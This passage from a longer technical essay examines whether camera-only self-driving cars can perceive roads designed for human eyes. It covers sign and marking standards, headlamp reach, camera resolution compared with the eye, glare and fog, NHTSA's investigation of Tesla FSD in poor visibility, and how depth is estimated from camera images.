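The American rules for signs, signals and road markings are in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, or MUTCD. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves certain shapes for a single purpose, so a driver can recognise the sign from its outline. Only a stop sign may be an octagon, and only a yield sign may be a downward-pointing triangle. Colours distinguish whole classes of sign, such as orange for roadworks. FHWA has reserved coral and light blue for uses it has not yet chosen.

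A sign must also show the same shape and a similar colour by day and by night. Most signs do this with retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source, so a driver sitting just above the headlamps sees the sign glow. Highway agencies measure this in candelas per lux per square metre. On a stop sign the white must return at least 35 of these units and the red at least 7, and the white must be at least three times as reflective as the red. White letters on an overhead green sign must return at least 250. An agency that runs a system for checking or replacing its signs complies even if some signs have fallen below the minimum, so a car has to cope with worn signs too.

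FHWA recommends at least one inch of letter height for every 30 feet of reading distance. Letters 16 inches high should therefore be legible from 480 feet, which a car at 60 mph covers in about five and a half seconds. At the limit of its reading distance, a letter spans 0.16 of a degree, nearly twice the size of the smallest letters that a person with normal sight can read on an eye chart. The number of pixels it fills depends on the camera.

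Lane markings also follow a code. A solid line discourages or forbids crossing, and a broken line permits it. FHWA sets the width of a normal line at 4 to 6 inches. Agencies had until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping these lines reflective enough to see at night.

### What drivers expect to see

Engineers design for a driver's expectations as well as for the eye. FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023) gives its purpose as meeting the "needs and expectancy of road users". *Driver expectancy in highway design and traffic operations* (Alexander and Lunenfeld, 1986) defines expectancy as how prepared a driver is to handle road situations predictably and successfully. Drivers bring some expectations from years of driving, such as that a motorway exit will be on the outer side of the road. They form others during the trip, so after ten gentle bends they expect the eleventh to be gentle too. When the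 road doesn't match their expectations, drivers react more slowly and make more mistakes.

Savolainen and colleagues list a test-track experiment in which 49 young drivers took an average of 1.10 seconds to react to an object they did not expect and 0.72 seconds when they knew one was coming. At 60 mph, a car travels about 33 feet in the extra 0.38 seconds.

*The Driver and the Road* (1971), an engineering paper, suggested that signs, signals and markings matter less to drivers than their own view of the road ahead. A wide carriageway with a central barrier and long slip roads looks fast, and few drivers on it would be ready for a cyclist. On a narrow street with parked cars and front doors, most would slow down without a sign. In 1995 the Dutch psychologist Jan Theeuwes and his colleague Godthelp turned this observation into a design principle, arguing that engineers should build "self-explaining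 roads", on which people know at once how to behave and what to expect. Theeuwes (2021), in *Self-explaining roads*, bases the principle on statistical learning, in which people pick up regularities from repeated exposure, so that drivers come to sort roads into types and expect certain things of each.

So a road's appearance guides only a driver who has already learned what such roads are like. In the notation used earlier, engineers rely on K, the driver's knowledge, as well as on E, the signal from the eyes. Neural networks are good at this kind of learning, which makes the reliance on K less of a problem for a camera-only car. A network trained on millions of miles of video can learn that motorways rarely have cyclists, and consistent road design makes this easier to learn, as it does for people. A cyclist who does appear on a motorway is harder to handle, because driving data contain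 few examples and the road's design doesn't help the car predict what the cyclist will do next.

### Cameras are necessary

Cameras are necessary if a car can't drive on today's roads without them, and sufficient if it needs no other sensor to perceive its surroundings. The premise that roads are designed for human eyes strongly supports the claim that cameras are necessary, since signal colours, the words on signs, brake lights and indicators reach drivers only as light. Lidar can detect lane lines and reflective signs because they return its pulses more strongly than the surfaces around them, but it can't tell a red light from a green one because it detects only its own pulses.

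Nobody building driverless cars seems to dispute that the cars need cameras, and cars with lidar have cameras too. They disagree about whether cameras are enough. To show that they are, the argument would need a much stronger premise than that roads are designed for human eyes. Everything a driver needs would have to be visible in all the conditions in which people drive, including things that no engineer put there to be seen.

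### What nobody designed

Engineers can put up a sign where deer often cross, but the driver still has to see the deer. A lost tyre or a ladder lying in the lane is usually lower than the two-foot object in the sight-distance rule. A child who runs out from between parked cars was hidden from the driver a second earlier, however well the engineers laid out the street. People detect deer, ladders and children by eye too, so these cases do not show that cameras are insufficient. But because road design has done nothing to make these things easy to see, evidence that cameras are sufficient has to come from what eyes and cameras can pick out.

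Bad weather undoes some of this design. Snow covers lane lines, and fog can hide a car well within the design distance. Engineers allow for a wet road but not for an icy one. FHWA puts braking deceleration at about 0.22 g on snow and 0.15 g on ice, so with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds a car needs about 770 feet to stop from 60 mph on snow and more than 1,000 on ice. A driver who can see 570 feet of road has to notice the ice and slow down. Drivers often fail to see ice, and cameras may too, though a camera-only car can also detect when its wheels begin to slip.

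Some road warnings are meant to be heard or felt. FHWA's definition of a traffic control device covers sounds and "tactile information" as well as colours, shapes and words, partly because pedestrians may be blind. For drivers, engineers cut rumble strips into the road, which shake the car and make a loud noise when a wheel crosses them. These strips are weak evidence against using cameras alone, because engineers install them mainly for people who have stopped looking at the road, which a computer does not do. The car's inertial unit would register the shaking anyway.

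A train horn is a better counterexample. Some level crossings have signs but no lights or gates, so a driver has to look along the track for trains, which trees or buildings may hide. The driver can still hear the horn. A car without microphones can't, just as it can't hear an ambulance siren, so it can only creep forward until its cameras can see along the track.

### Beyond the headlamps

The stopping-distance rule ensures that nothing blocks the driver's view, but not that there is light to see by. The American motoring organisation AAA measured how far different headlamps let a driver see an object that doesn't reflect light strongly, then calculated the highest speed at which a driver could stop within that distance under AASHTO's rules. The table gives the results from AAA's *Test Results* (2015).

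| Headlamp type | Low-beam distance | Low-beam speed limit | High-beam distance | High-beam speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen reflector | 300 ft | 39 mph | 400 ft | 48 mph |
| Halogen projector or high-intensity discharge | 400 ft | 45 mph | 500 ft | 55 mph |
| LED | 450 ft | 52 mph | 500 ft | 55 mph |

None of these lamps, even on high beam, gives a driver the 566 feet needed at 60 mph.

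The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates headlamps, uses a stricter test and finds less light. Its staff drive cars around a track and measure how far ahead the beams deliver 5 lux, a little brighter than the end of twilight. According to IIHS (2021), low beams reached between 125 and 460 feet, averaging just over 200. Under the engineers' assumptions, 200 feet is enough to stop from 30 mph. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Driving During the Day and Night, Darkness and Light* (2019) summarises research with similar results. One group found low beams inadequate above 30 to 40 mph, and another put the figure at about 20 mph. The studies define seeing differently, so some spread is expected, but all of them put the limit below ordinary motorway speeds.

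Drivers don't slow down to match, so night-time speeds are about the same as daytime speeds. In Washington State, the hours from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. account for a quarter of the miles driven on state roads and almost half the fatal crashes. Drink and tiredness explain part of that, but lighting matters too. After allowing for differences between drivers and roads, IIHS found that cars with good headlamps had 19% fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than cars with poor ones.

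People can drive at these speeds at night because much of what they look for is easy to see. Lane lines and signs reflect the headlamps, and other cars carry lights. AAA warns that seeing markings, signs and vehicles is different from seeing a non-reflective object in your path. In the dark, the premise that roads are designed for human eyes holds for what engineers and carmakers designed and is weakest for pedestrians, animals and debris. Hills make this worse. FHWA describes a "shadow zone" beyond a crest, where an object stays dark until it is in the direct line of the headlamps. If a driver whose eyes are 3.5 feet above the road can just see tail lights 2 feet up on the other side of a crest, the same line of sight in reverse means that a headlamp 2 feet up lights only what is more than 3.5 feet above the road at that distance.

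Human night driving is therefore weak evidence that light alone is enough, because people manage it partly by accepting a risk that the engineers' own rule would not allow. A camera-only car could match them by accepting the same risk. It could do better by driving more slowly than people do and by keeping its high beams on whenever the road is clear. Brumbelow's *Headlights* reports that only 18% of drivers with the chance to use high beams did so in a Michigan study. It also reports that the driver of one 2024 Subaru should be able to spot an obstacle in the left lane from 202 feet on low beam and 533 feet on high.

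Faster reactions would help most. With 200 feet of light, a car that began to brake within half a second could stop from about 57 mph on a dry road (at 0.7 g) and about 45 mph on a wet one (at 0.4 g). Its software would have to recognise a dark shape at the edge of the beam, which people are bad at unless they are looking for something. In experiments that Grüner and Ansorge review, drivers who had not been warned noticed objects by the road only slightly earlier on high beam than on low. A computer can search every frame equally thoroughly, but it can't find what the camera didn't record. Lidar supplies its own light, so the case for adding it is strongest here.

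### Changing roads for machines

Road authorities have begun to adapt roads to automated cars. The 2023 MUTCD includes a new Part 5 on automated vehicles, and Maryland Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls the manual the first American regulatory standard to offer such guidance. FHWA also now counts driving automation systems among the users that signs and signals can serve. Part 5 is advisory, and although Texas adopted it in November 2025, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025) states that agencies don't have to follow it.

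California's version took effect in January 2026. In *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), Caltrans, the state's transport department, asks agencies that want to help automated cars to consider lane and edge lines at least 6 inches wide, the top of the normal range. It also recommends dark contrast markings on pale concrete, evenly spaced broken lines and consistent positions for traffic lights along a route. Caltrans says research has shown that some marking practices help driving automation systems and either help human drivers or do them no harm, but it gives no figures for the size of the benefit.

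Two other Caltrans recommendations concern things that people hardly notice. LED lamps flicker too fast for the eye to see, but a camera with a short exposure can record a lit signal as dark, so Caltrans advises agencies to consider the refresh rate of LED signals. It also warns that lane lines that crews have not fully removed, and the scars that removal leaves, can cause automated cars to position themselves wrongly in roadworks.

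Most of these changes work through visible light, so they make a camera-only car's job easier and fit Musk's argument well. They also count a little against it, because they show that a machine can misread a road that people read easily. Roads built for human eyes suit cameras only to the extent that cameras and software work like eyes and brains. Much of the advice is good practice for everyone. A proposal before the NCUTCD, the committee that drafts changes to the manual, would remove dotted edge lines from Part 5's list of suggestions, because listing them there might seem to weaken rules that already require them.

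To keep machine-readable codes from getting in people's way, FHWA bans bar codes and similar graphics from the face of ordinary road signs, and Part 5 requires any code meant for driving automation to be invisible to the human eye. An ordinary colour camera might not detect such a code either, unless it has some sensitivity outside the visible range.

Signals that transmit data could change the argument more. Part 5 discusses radio links that would let a traffic light send its colour to approaching cars, or a level crossing report a train. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane while out of sight round a bend. No camera, lidar unit or human eye in the other car could detect that in time.

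China has pursued this idea on a larger scale. In 2024 its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside sensors and traffic signals send data to cars. If every signal did this, cars would no longer strictly need cameras to read traffic lights, which would remove one of the best reasons for saying that a car must have them. Cameras would remain just as adequate for the job. Caltrans presents the radio link as a complement that adds redundancy, and a car still has to see the light at junctions without the equipment.

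## How cameras compare with human eyes

The camera premise, that cameras capture as much of the information in light as eyes do, is the easiest of the four premises to test because engineers can measure both in the same units. The result depends on the property being measured and the generation of Tesla hardware in the car.

### Sharpness

A person with normal sight can barely distinguish details one sixtieth of a degree apart, so engineers usually put the resolution of central vision at 60 pixels per degree. Experiments with modern displays suggest that sharp-eyed people can resolve up to about 90. A camera's average resolution is the number of pixels across the image divided by the angle the image covers, in degrees.

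A letter 10 inches high on a road sign just meets the American guideline for legibility at 300 feet. At that distance it spans 10/3,600 of a radian, which is 0.159 of a degree or about 9.5 minutes of arc, so its height covers about 9.5 of the eye's notional pixels.

Tesla does not publish full specifications for its cameras. People who have taken its cars apart report sensors of 1,280 by 960 pixels in third-generation hardware, introduced in 2019, and 2,896 by 1,876 pixels in the fourth generation, introduced in 2023. The older cars have narrow, main and wide forward cameras, and the newer ones lack the narrow one. The table assumes that the newer main camera covers the same 50 degrees as the older one. The Waymo row describes the front camera in the company's public research dataset.

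| Eye or camera | Pixels across | Angle covered | Pixels per degree | Pixels on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye, centre of gaze | – | about 2° | 60 | 9.5 |
| Tesla third generation, narrow | 1,280 | 35° | 37 | 5.8 |
| Tesla third generation, main | 1,280 | 50° | 26 | 4.1 |
| Tesla third generation, wide | 1,280 | 120° | 11 | 1.7 |
| Tesla fourth generation, main | 2,896 | 50° (assumed) | 58 | 9.2 |
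| Waymo front camera, public dataset | 1,920 | 50° | 38 | 6.1 |

The smallest letters that a person with normal sight can read on an eye chart are five minutes of arc high, or five pixels if each minute counts as one. If a camera also needs five pixels per letter, the eye can read a 10-inch letter from about 570 feet, the fourth-generation main camera from about 550, and the third-generation main camera from about 245. At 60 mph, the third-generation camera can read the letter 2.8 seconds before the car reaches it, compared with 6.5 seconds for the eye. The narrow camera extends the third-generation distance to about 350 feet.

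These figures slightly overstate how much detail the cameras capture, because lenses blur, each pixel records only one colour, and the software may not use every pixel. Tesla's release notes for version 13 of FSD, from late 2024, listed full-resolution video as a new feature, so earlier versions must have discarded some detail. Waymo also shrank the images in its dataset. Its newest cars carry 17-megapixel cameras. If one of these covered 50 degrees, it would record about 100 pixels per degree, which is finer than human sight.

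Reading a sign also takes more detail than recognizing it. At 300 feet, a 30-inch stop sign is 12 pixels wide on the third-generation main camera, and its octagonal shape identifies it before the word is legible. Software can also combine several frames as the car approaches.

Seeing hazards matters more than reading letters. The American stopping-distance rule assumes a two-foot-tall object and gives a driver at 60 mph 566 feet to stop. At that distance, the object is five pixels tall on that camera and about 12 on the fourth-generation camera, or the equivalent of about 12 to the eye. Five pixels may be enough to detect the object but are hardly enough to identify it.

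Most American states require eyesight of 20/40 for an ordinary licence, which is half as sharp as normal and equivalent to 30 pixels per degree. Tesla's older main camera falls slightly short of that, but its narrow camera meets it. Studies of licensed drivers have found no clear link between acuity and crashes, so the shortfall does not show that the older cars are unsafe. But they do record less detail at a distance than most drivers see, and software cannot recover detail missing from every frame.

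### Field of view and attention

The eye has its 60 pixels per degree only at the centre of gaze. Acuity falls by half about 2.5 degrees away from the centre, and a common approximation for the sharpness at e degrees is

60/(1 + e/2.5) pixels per degree.

At 10 degrees this gives 12. The third-generation main camera, at 26, is therefore sharper than the eye beyond about three and a half degrees from where the driver is looking, and even the wide camera is sharper beyond about 12 degrees.

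Drivers make up for this by moving their eyes, which works well if they look in the right place. Two human eyes cover about 200 degrees horizontally without moving, and mirrors and head turns cover most of the rest, though not at the same time. Tesla's cameras cover the full circle in every frame. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds at 60 mph travels 176 feet without watching the road, while the cameras keep recording at the same rate.

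The number and placement of the cameras are the best evidence for Musk's claim that a camera-only car could drive better than a person. They help most with things people miss through inattention, such as a cyclist alongside or a car braking while the driver looks at a sign, and least when a driver is already looking at the right spot but cannot make out what is there.

### Bright light and darkness

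Makers of image sensors for cars commonly specify a range of about 120 decibels, which means the sensor can record a scene whose brightest parts are a million times as bright as its darkest. The eye handles a smaller range at any one moment, often put at about ten thousand to one, but a far larger range once it has had time to adapt. Cameras adjust their exposure within a few frames, which helps at the mouth of a tunnel, where human eyes can need many seconds to adapt.

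On paper, then, cameras should cope with a low sun better than people do. In practice the lens and windscreen scatter sunlight across the whole image, adding a veil of light that reduces contrast everywhere. If the road has luminance B, a pedestrian has luminance P and the veil adds L, the contrast between them is

(B − P)/(B + L).

If a sunlit road has a luminance of 3,000 candelas per square metre and a pedestrian in dark clothes has 1,500, the contrast between them is 50%. A veil of scattered light at 12,000 candelas per square metre reduces that to 10%, and a dirty windscreen makes the veil brighter. Light also scatters inside the eye, increasingly with age, but a driver can reduce the light reaching the eye by lowering the sun visor, putting on sunglasses or raising a hand.

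Cameras and human eyes are roughly equal at night. A dilated six-millimetre pupil gathers four times as much light as a three-millimetre lens opening, but a silicon sensor registers more than half of the light that reaches it, and the eye perhaps a tenth. In the dark, the eye also adds up light over about a tenth of a second. A camera taking 36 frames a second can expose each for at most 28 milliseconds, and a long exposure smears the image. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the scene across two or three pixels of the third-generation main camera.

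Software can make up some of the difference by adding frames together, and the camera still records some colour in light too dim for the eye to see it. Neither the eye nor the camera has a large enough advantage to change the earlier finding that ordinary headlamps light too little road for motorway speeds.

### Flicker and delay

Caltrans warns about flicker from LED lamps, many of which flash 100 times a second or more. The eye sees these lamps as steady because it blends flashes above about 60 a second, but a camera can miss the flashes. If a red light is lit for one millisecond in every ten, and a camera in bright sunshine exposes each frame for one millisecond, the exposure overlaps a flash in only about 20% of frames. The light looks dark in the rest.

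If a camera misses a flashing lamp in one frame, the lamp usually shows up in one of the next few, unless its flash rate is a multiple of the frame rate. A lamp that flashes 108 times a second completes exactly three cycles between frames at 36 frames a second, so a camera that misses it once will keep missing it. This is a weakness of cameras compared with eyes, but engineers know how to fix it. Newer sensors have extra, less sensitive pixels that can stay exposed for a whole cycle without overexposing.

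Cameras have an advantage over human eyes in delay. A new frame arrives every 28 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels about two and a half feet. An average driver takes more than a second to brake for something unexpected, though the car's total delay also includes processing and the brakes. Tesla announced in the version 13 release notes that it had halved the delay between light reaching the camera and the car's response, but gave no figure in milliseconds.

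### Moving, shading and cleaning the viewpoint

Drivers often lean forward to see round a parked van, shift sideways to look past a pillar, or wipe a misted window. Tesla's cameras are fixed in place, and the forward-facing side cameras sit in the door pillars, about level with the driver's head or slightly behind it. At a blind junction, the car therefore has to creep further out than it would with a driver leaning forward.

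The wipers clear the glass in front of the forward cameras, but most of the other cameras have no similar protection from dirt and spray. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026) reports that condensation can also form between a camera's lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it. Tesla could fix most of these problems with washers, heaters and more cameras, so they are weaknesses of its present cars more than of cameras in general.

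### Knowing that one cannot see

Fog, dust and glare lower the contrast of everything in view, for eyes and cameras alike. A driver's response depends on noticing the loss of visibility, which means estimating how far away an object could be and still be detected. A system can be good at detecting objects but poor at making this estimate, because software that looks for objects returns "nothing found" both for an empty road and for a road hidden by fog.

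Suppose fog limits the view to 60 metres. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for a computer (half a second to react and 0.4 g on a wet road), a car that correctly estimates this distance can travel at about 44 mph and still stop in time. A driver who takes the 2.5 seconds in the American design rule, and brakes as gently as the rule assumes, would have to keep to about 30 mph. But if the car's software is set for clear-day visibility and the car continues at 60 mph, it will hit a stationary vehicle at about 42 mph despite its quick reactions.

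Engineers can train a network to recognise poor visibility from signs in the images, such as lane lines that fade out too soon or patches of pixels at their maximum value. Making such a detector more sensitive reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Suppose visibility is badly degraded in one of every 200 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. About two alerts in three would then be false. Drivers soon learn to ignore such alerts, which tempts carmakers to make the alerts quieter or the detector less sensitive.

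### The American inquiry

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's cars drive in poor visibility with FSD switched on. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the four crashes that prompted the investigation, in which a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. Fortune (2024) reports that the fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The investigation, a preliminary evaluation numbered PE24031, covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

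On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that phase and began an "engineering analysis", EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek, the agency normally either drops the matter or seeks a recall after this stage. The stage usually takes no more than 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

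In the first phase of its investigation, in 2024, NHTSA defined the alleged defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In the second phase, in 2026, it redefined the defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras' view is degraded, a narrower question than whether cameras can see through fog.

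Tesla built its degradation detection system in 2021, when it began dropping radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. Newsday (2026) reported that Tesla said those three crashes would not have happened, which is stronger than the agency's wording. Tesla did not identify any benefit in the other six.

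The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's opening document for the second phase lists six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency also said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

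The crashes do not show whether the cameras or the software failed. Having people watch the recordings would help to determine which, and remote driving could too. The software would be at fault if viewers spotted the vehicle ahead in good time, and the camera would be if they saw only glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the video from each crash.

That request was one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The agency also asked how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another request covered the changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections. The answers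 would show how Tesla balanced false alarms against missed cases.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla submitted during the first phase. NHTSA called the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of "the limitations imposed by a vision-only OEDR system" (OEDR stands for object and event detection and response). NHTSA asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments.

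Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, and NHTSA's description of the document makes it more plausible, but the contents are not public. The title "Radar Saves Us" would also fit an engineer's proposal that Tesla tested and rejected.

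Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on glare (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The public may not see much of the reply. In December 2025, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of data on 22 crash reports (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025), and in March 2026 it did the same for eight more.

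The inquiry still appeared to be open in December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article published on 5 December, treats it as unresolved and mentions no recall. The article is labelled as written by AI from public information, so it is weak evidence.

### Tesla's answer to glare and fog

Tesla's main response to glare is what it calls "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA, the company told investors in April 2025 that this breakthrough eliminates camera degradation in glare.

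An ordinary camera turns the raw count from each pixel into a picture for people to look at, usually with 256 levels of brightness for each colour. This squeezes the brightest parts of the scene into the top few levels, where a pedestrian in front of a low sun can become indistinguishable from the white around them. A network that receives the raw counts still gets the small differences in brightness that this conversion loses.

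The method is sound, but it has limits. A pixel that has reached its maximum value cannot record any more light. The veil of scattered light also adds noise, because photons arrive at random. A count of 10,000 typically varies by about 100, or 1%, and a single pixel cannot reliably reveal a contrast smaller than that. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.1%, which helps much more with a large nearby object than with a small distant one. Raw counts could well reduce the problem a good deal, but they would not eliminate it.

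Raw counts help much less in fog. The contrast of a dark object against fog falls with distance d as

C = C₀e^(−3d/V),

where C₀ is its contrast up close and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Someone who can detect a 5% contrast sees a black object out to V. A camera sensitive enough to detect 1% sees it only about one and a half times as far, because the contrast falls exponentially. With 60 metres of visibility, that would extend the view to about 92 metres.

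The better answer to fog is to slow down. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusted the car's speed in bad weather, and Musk endorsed one owner's account of using it in fog. Slowing down does not require better cameras, but the car has to notice the fog first, and NHTSA is questioning whether it can.

Nobody outside Tesla seems to have published a test of photon counting or of the new speed control, and one owner's experience is not a substitute. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its own tests of photon counting, the hardware versions that can use it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each of the nine crashes. A fair independent test would involve driving the same car towards a dummy in measured fog and glare, with photon counting on and off, and recording the distances at which the software first detected the dummy and first warned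 the driver.

Tesla's public statements have claimed more than the physics supports. NHTSA asked the company to justify 15 examples, including its post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's post that it "can operate in all conditions". In its letter, the agency said drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD or that they needed to intervene. A driver can see that the road is foggy without knowing what the cameras are missing, and a driver who has lowered the sun visor may see well while glare obscures the cameras' view.

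### People in fog and glare

People crash in these conditions too. FHWA's road-weather figures have linked fog to roughly 25,000 crashes and more than 400 deaths a year in the United States. Fog may also worsen drivers' already poor judgement of speed. In a 1990s simulator experiment, people drove faster as the scene lost contrast, apparently because low contrast makes motion look slower. Later experiments, in which the fog thickened with distance as real fog does, found that drivers slowed down, so the effect on real roads is uncertain.

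People do not always slow down when they know they cannot see far, as their speeds at night show. A car that accurately estimated how far it could see, and always kept to a safe speed for that distance, would be safer than human drivers even if its eyesight were slightly worse.

The nine crashes are not enough to tell whether FSD does better or worse than people, because nobody has published how many miles it drives in fog and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD switched on, but not broken down by weather. The cars also had human supervisors. Drivers who saw the danger and braked in time prevented crashes that would have been counted, so the count is a poor guide to how the cars would do in the same conditions with nobody at the wheel.

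## How distance and motion are recovered from camera images

Eyes and cameras record the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so a brain or a computer has to work out the distance. Lidar measures distance directly, so distance is where a camera-only car is at the greatest disadvantage and where researchers can test the extraction premise with numbers.

### What one image leaves open

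If a point lies X metres to one side of a camera and Z metres ahead of it, the point appears

x = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If X and Z both double, x stays the same. One image therefore fits infinitely many scenes, including a real street and a one-tenth scale model a tenth as far away. This is why software can confuse an adult at 50 metres with a child at 25. To settle the distance, the software needs another fact, such as a second viewpoint or the true size of an object. The examples below assume f = 2,000 pixels, which falls between the main cameras of Tesla's third and fourth hardware generations.

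### Two viewpoints

Two cameras a distance b apart see the same point in slightly different places. The shift between the two images, called the disparity, is D = fb/Z, so the distance is Z = fb/D. If the measurement of the angle is wrong by a small amount δ, in radians, the error in distance is about

δZ = Z²δ/b.

At twice the distance, the error is four times as large.

Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, and a person with good stereo vision can detect a difference of about 20 arcseconds, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian, between the two eyes' views. Distance estimates from stereo vision are therefore uncertain by 15 centimetres at 10 metres and by 15 metres at 100 metres. This imprecision helps explain why drivers with one working eye manage so well.

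A car can place its cameras further apart than a person's eyes. KITTI, a public set of street recordings, came from a car whose cameras were 54 centimetres apart. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calculates that, for KITTI, an error of one pixel in the disparity changes an object's estimated distance by 10 centimetres at 5 metres and by 5.8 metres at 50 metres. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) used cameras 1.57 metres apart on a lorry. The best stereo network tested was wrong by an average of 2.5 metres for points within 50 metres, 8.3 metres between 50 and 150 metres, and 20 metres between 150 and 250 metres.

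Tesla mounts its forward cameras close together behind the windscreen, so it gains little from stereo at long range and has to rely on other cues.

### The road surface and familiar sizes

If the road is flat, an object's position in the image gives its distance. Suppose a camera is Y metres above the road and an object touches the road y pixels below the horizon. Then

Z = fY/y.

With a camera 1.4 metres up, the base of an object 100 metres away appears 28 pixels below the horizon. If the car's nose tilts down by 0.1 degrees and the software does not correct for it, the base moves up 3.5 pixels and the distance estimate becomes 114 metres. Ordinary braking tilts a car by more than that. If the road instead dips half a metre before the object, the estimate falls to 74 metres.

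Software can correct much of the camera's tilt by tracking the horizon or reading the car's inertial unit. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (2003), Stein, Mano and Shashua calculated how accurately one camera can measure distance and closing speed, and installed the resulting cruise control on a test vehicle. Such systems have long been practical when the task is limited to following the car ahead.

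Familiar size gives a separate estimate. An object H metres tall that fills h pixels is at

Z = fH/h.

*Telescope* (2026), a detector for very distant objects, estimates distances this way, using the average height of each class of object. The error grows in proportion to distance, not to its square. A car 5% taller than average appears 5% too close at any range. At 100 metres that is an error of 5 metres, much smaller than that of human stereo vision. But the software has to classify the object correctly. If it mistakes a 1.2-metre child for a 1.7-metre adult, it estimates the distance as 142 metres when the child is 100 metres away.

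A modern depth network learns whichever cues predicted distance in its training images instead of being programmed with these formulas, and those cues may not be the ones engineers expect. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested the MonoDepth network by pasting cars into street photographs. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network's estimate of distance increased roughly as it should. When they shrank the car without moving it, the estimate did not change. The network was using the car's ground-contact cue, not its size. It also corrected for only 60% to 70% of a change in the camera's tilt.

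Researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into road images to test a network that estimates depth. Neither had appeared in the training images, and the network did not reliably detect either one. When it missed one, its depth map showed flat road in that spot. Missing an object is much more dangerous than placing it a few metres too far away.

Newer networks are more accurate than MonoDepth. On Torc's recordings, the best single-camera network had average errors of 2.7, 10.6 and 28 metres in the same three distance bands, not much larger than the stereo system's. *MetricAnything* (2026) presents examples of a recent network producing plausible depth at night and in rain, but these examples do not show how often it fails.

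### The movement of the car

A moving car sees the same street from one place after another, so one camera can do the work of two. Suppose the car travels T metres straight ahead, and a fixed point moves from r₁ to r₂ pixels away from the spot the car is heading towards. The remaining distance to the point is

Z = Tr₁/(r₂ − r₁).

A post 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side starts 120 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car has travelled 5 metres, the post is 133.3 pixels from the centre, and the formula gives its distance as 45 metres. A one-pixel error in the shift changes that distance by 3 or 4 metres. The wheel sensors measure T, the distance travelled, without which the video would give only the shape of the street and not its size.

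This method works worst directly ahead of the car, where r₁ is close to zero and points hardly move in the image. It also assumes that the object is stationary. A car travelling ahead at the same speed does not change in the image, so the formula gives an infinite distance. Karpathy's reconstructed street was a favourable case, because most of a street does not move. For traffic, the software has to separate the other vehicles' motion from the car's own, usually with a network trained on many examples.

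### Time to collision

A driver who needs to brake may not need to know the distance at all. The psychologist David Lee, in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976), proposed that the time left before a collision is the simplest visual information that would be enough to control braking. The image supplies this time directly. An object W metres wide at distance Z spans an angle of about θ = W/Z. If the gap closes at speed V, the angle grows at a rate of WV/Z². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width:

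τ = θ/(growth rate of θ) = Z/V.

The distance Z divided by the closing speed V is the time to collision if that speed stays the same. According to Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle noted this relationship in his 1957 book *The Black Cloud*, and Lee was the first to see what it meant for drivers.

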